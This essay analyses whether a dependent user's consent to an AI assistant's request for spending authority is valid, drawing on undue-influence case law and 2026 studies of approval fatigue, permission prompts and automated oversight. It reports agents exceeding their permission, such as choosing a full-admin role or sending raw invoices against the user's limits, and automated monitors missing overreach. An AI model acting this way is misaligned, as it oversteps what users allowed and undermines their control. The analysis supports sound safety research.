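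Telling people their rights also has limits. In an HIV trial in Haiti, participants understood the study well and knew that taking part was voluntary, but 11% gave answers suggesting that their own consent was not freely given. One such answer was that volunteering is an irreversible commitment to stay in the study.

Dekking and colleagues recommend using both safeguards. They also want patients to be able to ask for an independent counsellor, and doctors and nurses to disclose their interest in the research. But they don't treat every dependent patient's consent as doubtful. A doctor may be the best person to explain a specialised trial, as long as a nurse takes the consent.

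Dana's assistant both helps her and asks her to accept more of the company's service. The company could separate these roles by having the assistant explain the permission and collecting her answer on a different screen. But that screen would still belong to the company, so this would be much like using a nurse with a recruitment target.

### How many people depend on an assistant?

The best evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of "situational disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during a week in December 2025. A conversation disempowers a person in this sense if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less faithful to their values.

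A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion, or in which a user let it make their moral judgements or asked it to make personal decisions or write personal messages for them.

They also looked for four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely but aren't disempowering in themselves: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and vulnerability. Claude graded each from none to severe. A moderately reliant user has difficulty functioning without the AI, and a severely reliant one cannot.

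About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Severe potential for disempowerment was rarer. The most common kind, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Both the potential for disempowerment and signs that it had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written, generally increased with each amplifying factor.

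Part of this relationship probably comes from overlapping definitions. Someone who asks Claude what to do before every step may count both as reliant and as handing over their actions, and the same model graded both from the same transcript. The study also covered only one assistant, and several conversations could come from the same person. It could not follow anyone over eight months, and it did not measure whether reliant users grant broader permissions.

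In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. A dependent user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a decision served them well.

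These ratings could also give companies a bad incentive, because developers use human feedback to train models. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer, on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering replies.

Emotional dependence is rarer than severe vulnerability, at least by one company's estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Attachment is a sign of unhealthy reliance when it comes at the expense of the user's relationships, obligations or well-being. OpenAI warns that such rare cases are hard to measure and that its system flags some people wrongly. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related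 work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February. If the earlier rate still held, 0.15% of them would be about 1.35 million people. That figure would not include someone who feels no particular attachment to ChatGPT but cannot keep up with their mail without it.

A company also has power over people who depend on its assistant, because it can take the assistant away. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model with a reputation for being too agreeable. By OpenAI's count, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. Protests had saved GPT-4o once before, but this time OpenAI was determined to shut it down. The company that controls the model is therefore the party most likely to have ascendancy over a dependent user.

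### What the company gains

Reliance is more worrying when the company has an interest in how the user answers. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) uses Amazon's Alexa for Shopping as an example of a conflict of interest. The agent uses a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend products and make purchases, including from other shops. Amazon gains if customers stay in its app, and it can collect data on what they buy from competitors. It could also steer them towards its advertisers. The paper doesn't show that Amazon does this, but notes that customers aren't told how the agent weighs their interests against Amazon's.

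An agent with access to several accounts can infer things its user never disclosed, such as financial distress or cognitive decline. A company that profits from a user's agreement could therefore know when she is most likely to give it.

Telling users about the conflict would help only a little. Disclosure protects people who have the time, attention and skill to assess it, and another source of help if they dislike what they learn. At 1 a.m., with an eviction notice and nobody else to ask, Dana has little of any of these.

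### Would a duty of loyalty settle the matter?

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that companies that develop or deploy consumer agents owe users a duty of loyalty, at least in areas such as finance and health. A person or company with such a duty, called a *fiduciary*, must put the other person's interests first within the task entrusted to them. The duty would fall on companies because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Courts are unlikely to impose it on their own, so it would require legislation or regulation.

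The proposal includes four obligations:

- Companies must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent.
- They must not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that seriously harm the users' interests.
- They may use data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
- They must get the user's agreement before certain high-stakes actions.

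A duty of loyalty would not make doubtful consent valid. Courts assume that solicitors and trustees have influence over the people they serve, even though both owe strict duties of loyalty.

A duty of loyalty would not forbid such requests either. A solicitor who noticed that a client was about to miss a deadline and didn't ask for instructions would be serving the client badly. Similarly, loyalty might even require Dana's assistant to ask whether it should send a reply to her landlord, though it would not require the assistant to ask for £1,500 a month.

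The proposal has a gap because the duty covers only what the user has already delegated, which excludes a request for more authority. A company could argue that it owes Dana no loyalty over the new permission until she grants it.

The rule on data closes part of this gap. Dana's assistant learned about the eviction by reading her email. If the company used that information to decide when to ask for spending authority, it used her data for something other than carrying out her instructions. If lawmakers applied the rule on high-stakes actions to payments like these, it would also conflict with the part of the request that lets the assistant pay without asking.

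A loyal company would ask only for authority that it would recommend even if it gained nothing from the user's consent. Outsiders would find this hard to check. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely see breaches of loyalty and usually lose little from each one, so private lawsuits would not be enough to enforce a duty of loyalty.

### People who rely on an assistant by choice

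Treating reliance as a warning sign could insult people who have good reasons to rely on an assistant. A blind man may want an assistant to read his post and pay his bills because it gives him more privacy than asking a neighbour. A woman who cannot leave home may prefer the assistant to a carer who comes twice a week. They may have compared the alternatives more carefully than most users do.

Philosophers who defend *relational* accounts of autonomy argue that nobody governs their life entirely alone. We form our values among other people, test our decisions by talking to them, and often need their help to carry those decisions out. Dependence can therefore support autonomy when it helps people live by their own values.

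Dekking and colleagues similarly say that patients' preferences are not necessarily better when formed without a doctor's help. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to an AI or losing a skill to it need not be disempowering. Someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost nothing they need to live by their values. Even in *Allcard*, Lord Justice Bowen said that people under intense religious influence are free to give their property away, and "not the less free because they are enthusiasts".

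Reliance alone doesn't trigger the legal presumption. Lord Nicholls did not think that a wife's guarantee of her husband's debts normally called for an explanation, since couples usually share their financial gains and losses. Similarly, a blind man's reasons for letting an agent pay his regular bills are obvious. The same permission might need explaining if another user granted it during a crisis.

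Lord Nicholls also rejected the idea that solicitors should investigate whether each wife was under her husband's influence. Many wives would be outraged by the questions, and their answers would do little to establish whether they were. He wanted banks to follow the same protective steps whenever a wife guaranteed her husband's debts. Companies could likewise take more care over large, open-ended permissions for every user, which would spare disabled people having to prove they are not too dependent on the assistant.

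But a considered choice to rely on an assistant does not clear every later request of suspicion. The first judge in *Allcard* gave great weight to Miss Allcard's decision to join the sisterhood, whereas the Court of Appeal looked at her position when she made the gifts. Someone may have thought carefully about letting an assistant write letters without considering whether it should spend money. Some people also have less choice about relying on an assistant. Sharma and colleagues estimate that in about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed.

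### Dana after eight months

Using an assistant every day does not by itself show the kind of trust that concerns the courts, since people use many tools daily without relying on their judgement. But Dana's assistant reads her letters and suggests what to say, and she has few people to ask instead, so she relies on its judgement as well as its convenience. The argument for a presumption is weaker than in M's case, because the assistant has handled Dana's correspondence but not her money.

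The request calls for an explanation, because an eviction notice does not show why the assistant would need open-ended spending authority. The company would not keep Dana's money as the sisterhood kept Allcard's, which makes the case less serious. But it would gain more of her data and business, and she would find it harder to leave.

The company should therefore have to show that Dana agreed for reasons of her own. This is fair because the company can keep records of what the assistant told her, which smaller permissions it offered and why it asked that night, while Dana has only her memory of a bad evening. The company's case would be stronger if she had asked for the payment feature weeks earlier, or had refused previous requests and received the same service afterwards.

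Independent advice would also help. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls described how a solicitor should advise a wife before she guarantees her husband's debts. The solicitor meets her face to face, without her husband, and explains in plain language what she is signing and how badly it could turn out. The solicitor also makes clear that the decision is hers and asks whether she wants to go ahead or negotiate, perhaps for a lower limit on the guarantee. She may go ahead with a bad deal even if the solicitor disapproves.

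Dana's assistant could and should cover most of these points. But even a very good explanation from it, in the same chat or a new one, wouldn't be independent advice, because her reliance on the assistant is the reason she needs that advice.

The company might offer a second AI model as an adviser. *Etridge* gives this some support, since Lord Nicholls allowed the wife's solicitor to act for her husband as well. A separate solicitor would cost more, and she might prefer one she knew, but he allowed it because a solicitor advising the wife owes duties to her alone, must stop if there is a real risk that other interests will affect the advice, and may have to pay damages if the advice is negligent. The company would have to accept comparable duties for the second model's advice. Even when solicitors gave the advice, the wives' lawyers complained that it was often a charade.

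| Possible adviser | Interest in Dana's answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same assistant | The company gains from a yes | She already depends on it |
| Another model from the same company | The company gains from a yes | Nobody owes Dana a separate duty |
| A rival company's assistant | The rival may want her custom | It may not know the terms or her circumstances |
| A friend | Usually none | Dana has few, and they may not understand agents |
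| A housing adviser | Usually none | Probably not available at 1 a.m. |

A housing adviser is probably the best choice, since Dana needs help with the eviction anyway. The adviser would need to know what the permission allows. *Etridge* required banks to send the wife's solicitor the relevant financial information, and Dana's assistant could similarly write the adviser a short statement of the spending limit, the duration, the permitted purposes and what the company gains.

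Compulsory advice would be hardest on isolated people. A user with several friends could get the payment feature the next day, while Dana might never get it. Since advice is only one way to rebut the presumption, the company could instead let her wait and decide again, with smaller options available and no loss of help in the meantime. That would be weaker evidence than a conversation with someone independent, so it would suit a modest, time-limited permission better than the one the assistant requested.

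The company should not treat months without a complaint as proof that Dana agreed freely. Allcard's delay in suing counted against her because she had already left the sisterhood. Dana still uses the assistant every day, and whatever led her to agree may also keep her from complaining.

The letter to her landlord raises no such doubt, because ordinary motives explain why Dana would tell the assistant to send it.

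## How much does an approval click show?

If Dana agrees, the company will have a record that someone tapped "Allow" on her phone at, say, 1.04 a.m. In a later dispute, the company would probably start from that record.

An approval click is good evidence of a choice only if the person would have refused a bad request. A teacher who gives every essay an A tells you very little about any one essay. Several studies from 2026 measured how often people refuse when they should.

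### Dangerous commands in a coding test

The largest study concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which used to ask by default before running commands on the user's computer. People who see many such requests pay less and less attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and its competitor Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

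Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the real one in the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the dangerous command had no effect. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.

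Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change. Fatigue evidently made the testers worse at this, but it can't fully explain why they approved so many dangerous commands, because they approved roughly five in six even when they were fresh.

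In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That isn't alarming in itself, since most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. But the testers approved 86% of dangerous requests. The two figures come from different groups of people, so the comparison is rough. Still, if one person approved ordinary and dangerous requests at these rates, their approval would hardly help you tell the two apart.

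There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure directly to Dana. Anthropic sells the product, built the automated check and commissioned the test. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a sensible person might approve a risky command with nothing to lose. Dana might be more careful with her rent money than a tester is with a practice folder. The testers also weren't selected for distress, dependence or pressure.

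### Everyday requests in plain language

People refused far more often in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which studied 113 people who did not work in software. Seven of the 18 actions in its simulated day went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

They were also selective, which suggests they read the requests. Only 21% let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, and about a third let it read their bank transactions or buy a $25 airport lounge pass, but 88% let it ring the airport to confirm a flight. Some of these approvals may also have been good decisions, since many travellers would welcome the phone call even though they hadn't asked for it.

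The contrast with Anthropic's testers doesn't show that ordinary people are more careful than professionals, because the two groups saw different kinds of prompts. This study's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient where there was one. The study used only 18 prompts, and more than a third involved overreach, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones.

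People's sense of control is a poor guide to how well they are protected. Another group in the same study set standing rules in advance, such as whether the assistant could spend money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about as a result. This group blocked the least overreach, yet its members felt about as much in control as the other participants.

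The 205 participants in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* often shared more data than a task needed, and none gave the right permission for every item. They were much more cautious about sharing data they recognised as sensitive, and withheld their US social security number 46% of the time even when the task required it.

Some participants noticed the agent's mistakes. When it asked for unnecessary data along with the necessary data, the proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 79%, and the proportion who chose "always share" at least once fell from 83% to 74%. But participants who wrongly believed that the agent needed an item shared it 78% of the time. Even when they had correctly judged an item unnecessary, they shared it about 38% of the time, so the click did not always match the person's own view of what the task required.

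### Why people reject plans but approve prompts

Claude Code also shows users a plan before it starts some tasks. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users of the same product can therefore give a request real thought or approve it by reflex, depending on what they are asked.

A user may reject a plan just because they want the work done in a different order, and plans probably need changing more often than single commands do. So the 39% figure shows that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but not that they would catch a harmful step buried in one.

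The most likely explanation is that people know what they wanted, so they can tell whether a plan fits. To judge a command, they would have to work out its effects, and the prompt may not contain the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it lets any code hidden in the script run on the user's computer.

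Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In most, an agent had caused damage or someone had shown how it could. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to support a decision (some reports involved both). People rarely report cases where nothing goes wrong, so these figures don't measure how often approvals fail. But they show two ways a log can record permission for an act that no user considered.

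*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether better information helps people judge approval requests. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks innocent, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

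| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 57% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 68% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 77% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a short statement of their combined effect | 24% | 82% | 33 seconds |

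Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect was too small for a study of this size to confirm. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also approved slightly fewer of the safe requests, and found this prompt considerably more demanding than the short one.

Someone who approves the short version has agreed to send a file to an auditor, but not to disclose the raw invoices, because nobody told them about the invoices. However carefully they read, their click can't show agreement to a consequence that the prompt left out.

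If Dana's assistant showed her a letter and asked "Shall I send this letter to your landlord?", she could answer because she knows what she wants to tell him. The request to let it pay up to £1,500 a month is harder to judge, though it looks just as simple, because she would have to predict months of decisions by a piece of software. In that respect, the request is more like the setup script than like a plan.

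### Approving in order to be left alone

People may also grant broad permissions just to stop the questions. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Many of the users in Zhong and colleagues' reports who let everything through did so to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

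Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and the testers' results suggest that people who say they read carefully may overestimate how careful they are.

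Time pressure had the same effect as repetition. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". Another, with three hours to finish a job, stopped reading the agent's work. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that software should not treat it as proof of what the user wants in future.

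Some of these broad permissions may have a more favourable explanation, which is that experienced users watch the agent and step in instead of checking each step in advance. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes another Anthropic study, in which people new to Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

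That works for someone who is at the screen, knows what normal progress looks like and can undo a mistake. It wouldn't work for Dana if the assistant paid a bill while she was asleep. A user may click "Always allow" because they trust the agent, plan to supervise it in another way, or are sick of being asked, and the log entry is the same in each case.

### Can an automated check replace the question?

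If people approve almost everything, a company might reasonably stop asking and let software review the agent's actions. In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model reviews actions "instead of you", according to the company's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

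This probably prevents harm. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose which mode to work in, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence, because the testers and the software judged the same commands.

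An automated check can also stop an agent's authority from growing unnoticed. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it. For Dana, a similar check might stop a payment to a stranger's account or a letter that conceded her landlord's case.

However, it cannot supply her agreement to the assistant's paying her bills in the first place. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that a model can judge a user's intent only from what the user has said, so improving the model won't produce information the user never gave. They also point out that none of the 21 working agent systems they surveyed relied on a model to judge intent. That point is already dated, since auto mode does this for a great many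 people, but the argument about missing information doesn't depend on which products companies sell.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that an early version of the check missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something that looked like approval as consent, without establishing how far the approval went. For example, a user had told Claude to clean up a set of proposed changes, and the check took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

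It is fair to say that a user who compared the options and chose auto mode has agreed to let it decide, at least for actions within the task they set. That claim is much weaker for a user who starts in auto mode because it is the default.

Predicting the user's answer has the same defect. The model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* correctly predicted people's data-sharing decisions 85% of the time. Such a model could save users many questions, but predicting that Dana would tap "Allow" isn't the same as getting Dana's permission. A model trained on the choices of people who overshare will also learn to overshare.

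### Would fewer questions get better answers?

The best argument for automated review is that it could leave people with few enough requests to consider each one carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical reviewers of an agent's work. One faces hundreds of requests and approves a malicious action around the three-hundredth, while the other gets only five and reads each of them. The second arrangement works better even though it has less oversight on paper. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a submission in which Microsoft similarly wants people to review only the actions that are uncertain or have a larger impact.

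The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports this argument, whereas *Oversight Has a Capacity* relies on modelling rather than experiments with people. The study of the simulated day supports it less. For one group, an automated reviewer handled the routine actions and passed on ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, while those who decided on all 18 actions spent about 8. Yet they approved 46% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% in the other group.

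Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the gap between the groups is small. A study lasting several weeks could well produce a different result. But this result suggests that asking people fewer questions won't necessarily improve their answers. They also need to see from the question what is wrong with the request.

A company could also misuse the argument for fewer questions by presenting standing authority as a cure for approval fatigue, since Dana would have no payments left to approve once she agreed. But fewer prompts help only if she can give the attention she saves to the decisions that matter most, and whether an agent may pay without asking is one of them. A system that filters out routine prompts should still ask her that question.

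### From calm testers to frightened users

None of these studies recruited people because they were distressed, dependent on an assistant or under pressure from someone else, but some inferences about Dana are still reasonable.

If calm professionals approve most of the dangerous commands they are shown, a click alone can't establish that a frightened person has understood a request. Being upset also won't help her notice an important consequence that the approval card leaves out. Programmers with deadlines say they stop reading, and a tenant who believes she has a 9 a.m. deadline may well do the same.

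In version (b), Dana may also approve out of habit. After eight months of daily use, she has probably dealt with hundreds of harmless drafts and notices from her assistant, and the request for spending authority might look like one more. This is a plausible extrapolation from what happened to Anthropic's testers, but their sessions were coding tasks rather than months of everyday use.

Nobody knows whether distress itself makes people approve more. A frightened person might accept anything that promised relief, or she might become more protective of her money and refuse a permission that would have helped her. In the earlier study of cancer patients, anxiety was not associated with poorer understanding. Nobody has tested whether dependence makes people refuse less often, or whether people in a panic can judge a plan as well as Claude Code's users seem to.

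Companies could study part of this without frightening anyone. They could compare how often users refuse the same request at 1 a.m. and at 1 p.m., or measure how often people who grant standing authority at night withdraw it the next day. A high rate of withdrawal would suggest that users hadn't thought carefully about many of the original approvals.

Dana's yes would also be more convincing if she had refused earlier requests. The company would still need to know that the yes was hers. In version (c), her brother could have tapped "Allow" unless the app checks a face or a fingerprint.

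## Can a model recognise doubtful consent, and what do developers tell it to do?

An approval record shows only that somebody tapped a button, but the assistant also has the surrounding conversation. By the time it asks Dana for spending authority, it has read the eviction notice and whatever she has typed about it. Some of that may give it reason to doubt her consent.

### Signs in a conversation

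The clearest sign of doubtful consent is what the person writes. If Dana types "I can't think, just make this go away", she is describing her own state, and an assistant needs no knowledge of psychology to take her seriously. The time of day is weaker evidence, because a nurse on night shifts may be halfway through her working day at 1 a.m. A quick answer is informative when the decision is complicated, since nobody can weigh an open-ended spending permission in two seconds. The model knows the time only if the app supplies it, and the app also has to measure how long the person took to answer and pass that on.

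Contradictions between a user's statements may be a more useful sign of doubtful consent. Suppose Dana wrote at midnight that nobody else was to touch her savings, and an hour later agreed to let the assistant spend £1,500 a month. She may have changed her mind, but it would be odd for the assistant not to ask. Mentions of other people matter too. "He says I have to do this tonight" suggests pressure, while "my brother thinks it's a good idea" suggests ordinary advice.

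*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists similar cues for an "autonomy vulnerability situation", in which a person's decision-making is impaired, under pressure or at risk of being replaced. The cues are signs of coercion, requests for confirmation and the delegation of consequential choices. The last cue is hard to apply to agents, because people use them to delegate, and letting an agent choose a hotel is not a sign of trouble.

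In a typed conversation, the model also can't hear Dana's voice or tell whether she has been drinking. If her brother is standing behind her, the model doesn't know what he says unless she types it. Professionals who assess mental capacity by video have the same difficulty, even though they can see the person's face. McWilliams, Ariyo and colleagues (2024), in *Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world*, interviewed 44 people who do this work in England and Wales, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and lawyers. Most found remote assessment acceptable in general but inadequate for spotting coercion. One lawyer told the interviewer, "I don't know who's in the room with you behind you".

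The model may not have the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, said that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations, keeping the newest and most relevant parts. If Dana mentioned her brother's demands early in a long night, that message could be gone by the time she says yes.

Calm, articulate answers can also be misleading. Some professionals who work with brain injury told McWilliams and colleagues that people can do well in an office interview and still make bad decisions in daily life. Dana could likewise write a clear paragraph about the permission while believing she will be homeless by Friday.

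An assistant is better placed than these professionals to assess a person repeatedly. Several of them liked video because it let them see a person more than once, at a time that suited the person. An assistant that has worked for Dana for eight months can compare tonight's messages with last month's and ask again tomorrow.

### How accurate is detection?

The published figures on distressed users provide little evidence of how accurately AI systems detect distress. The estimate that 1 in 300 Claude conversations shows severe vulnerability comes from an AI model grading transcripts, and OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment also comes from automated detection. Both figures measure how often a system detected these signs. To calculate an error rate, someone would need to check the results against an independent judgement of the same people.

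Xu and colleagues want AI systems to recognise vulnerable situations, but concede that current systems cannot do so reliably. Although they report no measurements, the concession is some evidence because their proposal depends on this ability.

Detecting doubtful consent is probably harder than detecting a crisis. Someone who is thinking of suicide may write about it, which gives a model words to respond to. But if a user agrees to a permission because her brother is glaring at her, she may write only "yes, go ahead", just as she would if she agreed freely.

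A model's judgements about doubtful consent are also hard to check. A blood test can confirm or refute a doctor's suspicion, but no such test exists for capacity or undue influence. The best available standard is the judgement of trained people, who often disagree.

### How far do professionals disagree?

How closely assessors agree about a patient's capacity depends on the patients and the method. McWilliams and colleagues cite a study of 55 recently admitted psychiatric patients in which assessors agreed closely, whether they interviewed the patient separately or watched the same film. In another study, experienced psychiatrists agreed less closely about whether 188 people with Alzheimer's disease could consent to research. The five doctors in the videotape experiment described earlier agreed less than either group.

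Undue influence is harder still, because many of the professionals weren't sure what it meant. They thought serious cases were rare, and many stressed that persuasion is a normal part of family life. Some suspected their colleagues of misusing the idea, and a clinical psychologist who worked with young people called it "a clinician's way of saying I don't agree with what the parents want".

Training was patchy. Several lawyers had studied undue influence and followed the case law, while some of the others relied on intuition. One psychologist said that assessors learn the legal test for capacity by rote, and don't look for influence because it isn't on the list. This matters for AI agents because the professionals worried about influence most when the decision was financial, such as making a will or giving someone a power of attorney. Those are also the human decisions most like Dana's. (The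 interviewees were describing their own work, and nobody observed them doing it, so actual practice may be worse.)

The usual remedy is to see the person alone, but that doesn't always settle the matter. One psychologist sent a controlling woman out of the room and then concluded that the man she had been speaking for had the capacity to decide to give away a large sum, even if doing so was unwise. A social worker described a woman who still did not want to stop seeing the man thought to be coercing her, even though they were no longer in contact. He might still have been controlling her, or she might simply have wanted to see him. The social worker thought the coercion was probably real and that only serious counselling could undo it, but none was available.

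A developer could train a model on experts' verdicts and measure how often it agreed with them. A high score would show that the model's verdicts match those of these particular experts, but it wouldn't show that the model is right where experts are divided.

Some of the professionals begin with an informal or "soft" assessment, and carry out a full one only if it raises concerns. The *Mental Capacity Act* does not mention this arrangement, but it is a sensible way to decide who needs a full assessment. It also suggests a more modest use for a model. A model that detected something wrong in Dana's messages would be doing the informal assessment, though a company might mistakenly treat the result as a full one.

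### Why most flags would be wrong

The following illustrative calculation uses the earlier estimate for Claude that 1 conversation in 300 involves severe vulnerability. The accuracy figures are invented and fairly generous.

Suppose a company runs a detector on 300,000 conversations. The detector has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the conversations in which the user is severely vulnerable. Its *specificity* is 95%, meaning it leaves 95% of the others unflagged.

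| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely vulnerable | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not severely vulnerable | 14,950 | 284,050 | 299,000 |
| Total | 15,850 | 284,150 | 300,000 |

Only 900 of the 15,850 flags are right, or about 5.7%. The general formula, with *p* for the rate of vulnerability, is:

share of flags that are right = (*p* × sensitivity) ÷ (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

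The detector wrongly flags only 1 in 20 people who are not severely vulnerable, but there are 299 of them for every person who is. Raising the sensitivity would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all 1,000 severely vulnerable users, only 6.3% of its flags would be right. Raising the specificity would help much more. At 99% specificity, about 23% of flags would be right, and at about 99.7%, half would be.

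The other way to improve the figure is to check conversations where vulnerability is more common. If the company checked only people who had just mentioned losing their home, and 1 in 20 of them were severely vulnerable, the original detector's flags would be right about 49% of the time. The 1 in 20 is also invented, but it shows why a flag in Dana's conversation could be more likely to be right than the same flag in a conversation about holiday plans.

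Even a correct flag would not show that the person can't decide, because the studies of frightened and ill patients found that many kept the abilities that capacity requires. If half of the 900 could still make the decision in front of them, a company that treated every flag as a finding of incapacity would be right about 3% of the time.

In the example there are nearly 17 false flags for each true one, so a flag can justify a gentler default but not the conclusion that the user is incapable. A response to a flag is worthwhile if it helps a vulnerable user more than 17 times as much as it harms someone flagged by mistake. Offering to send one letter now and discuss payments tomorrow probably meets that test, since it delays most people by a few hours and could save someone their rent. Refusing to send the letter at all probably doesn't, because some of the 17 people flagged by mistake also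 have a landlord waiting for an answer.

Measures that depend on a flag would not protect the 100 vulnerable people the detector missed, which is a reason to build the most important protections into the request itself.

### Situations instead of labelled groups

A developer could avoid having to judge a user's mood by applying stricter rules to groups known to be at higher risk. For example, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) set out principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17, who have different developmental needs from adults. These principles apply because of the user's age, whatever the conversation is about.

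In October 2026, Xu and colleagues published an argument against relying on such groups. They write about AI that talks to people in a warm, human way, as a companion or adviser, but most of their argument also applies to agents.

Xu and colleagues begin with the difficulty of completing a list of vulnerable groups. Minors and older people belong on it, but so do bereaved people, carers, refugees and people with psychiatric diagnoses, and there is no obvious place to stop. The groups also overlap. Xu and colleagues imagine a 78-year-old who has heart failure, lives alone and is grieving for a spouse, and ask which rule should apply if the rules for those groups conflict. Applying the strictest rule would give the least help to people with the most troubles.

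Vulnerability also changes over time. Someone who is fine in January may not be in March, after a divorce or a lost job. Dana, for example, was an ordinary tenant in the afternoon and would not have been on any list of vulnerable users.

Their last objection is to the label. Classifying someone as fragile can stigmatise them, and it gives others an excuse to override what they say they need. It also restricts people who have the label even when they are doing well, while offering no protection to anyone without it who is struggling badly.

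Xu and colleagues propose that systems respond to a *vulnerability situation*, which they define by four things together: the user's condition, the content of the conversation, how the relationship is developing, and the setting, such as whether the system remembers past conversations and whether the company profits from engagement. Belonging to a group can still raise the starting level of protection, but it should not decide the response by itself. Xu and colleagues think this higher starting level is essential for children, because the main risks to them may not show up in any one conversation.

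This seems right for adults. It fits the law's view of capacity, and it would let Dana's assistant treat her differently on Monday night than on Wednesday morning. But it gives up the main advantage of lists, that they are easy to apply and check. An outsider can check whether a company restricts 15-year-olds' accounts much more easily than whether a model correctly recognised a situation.

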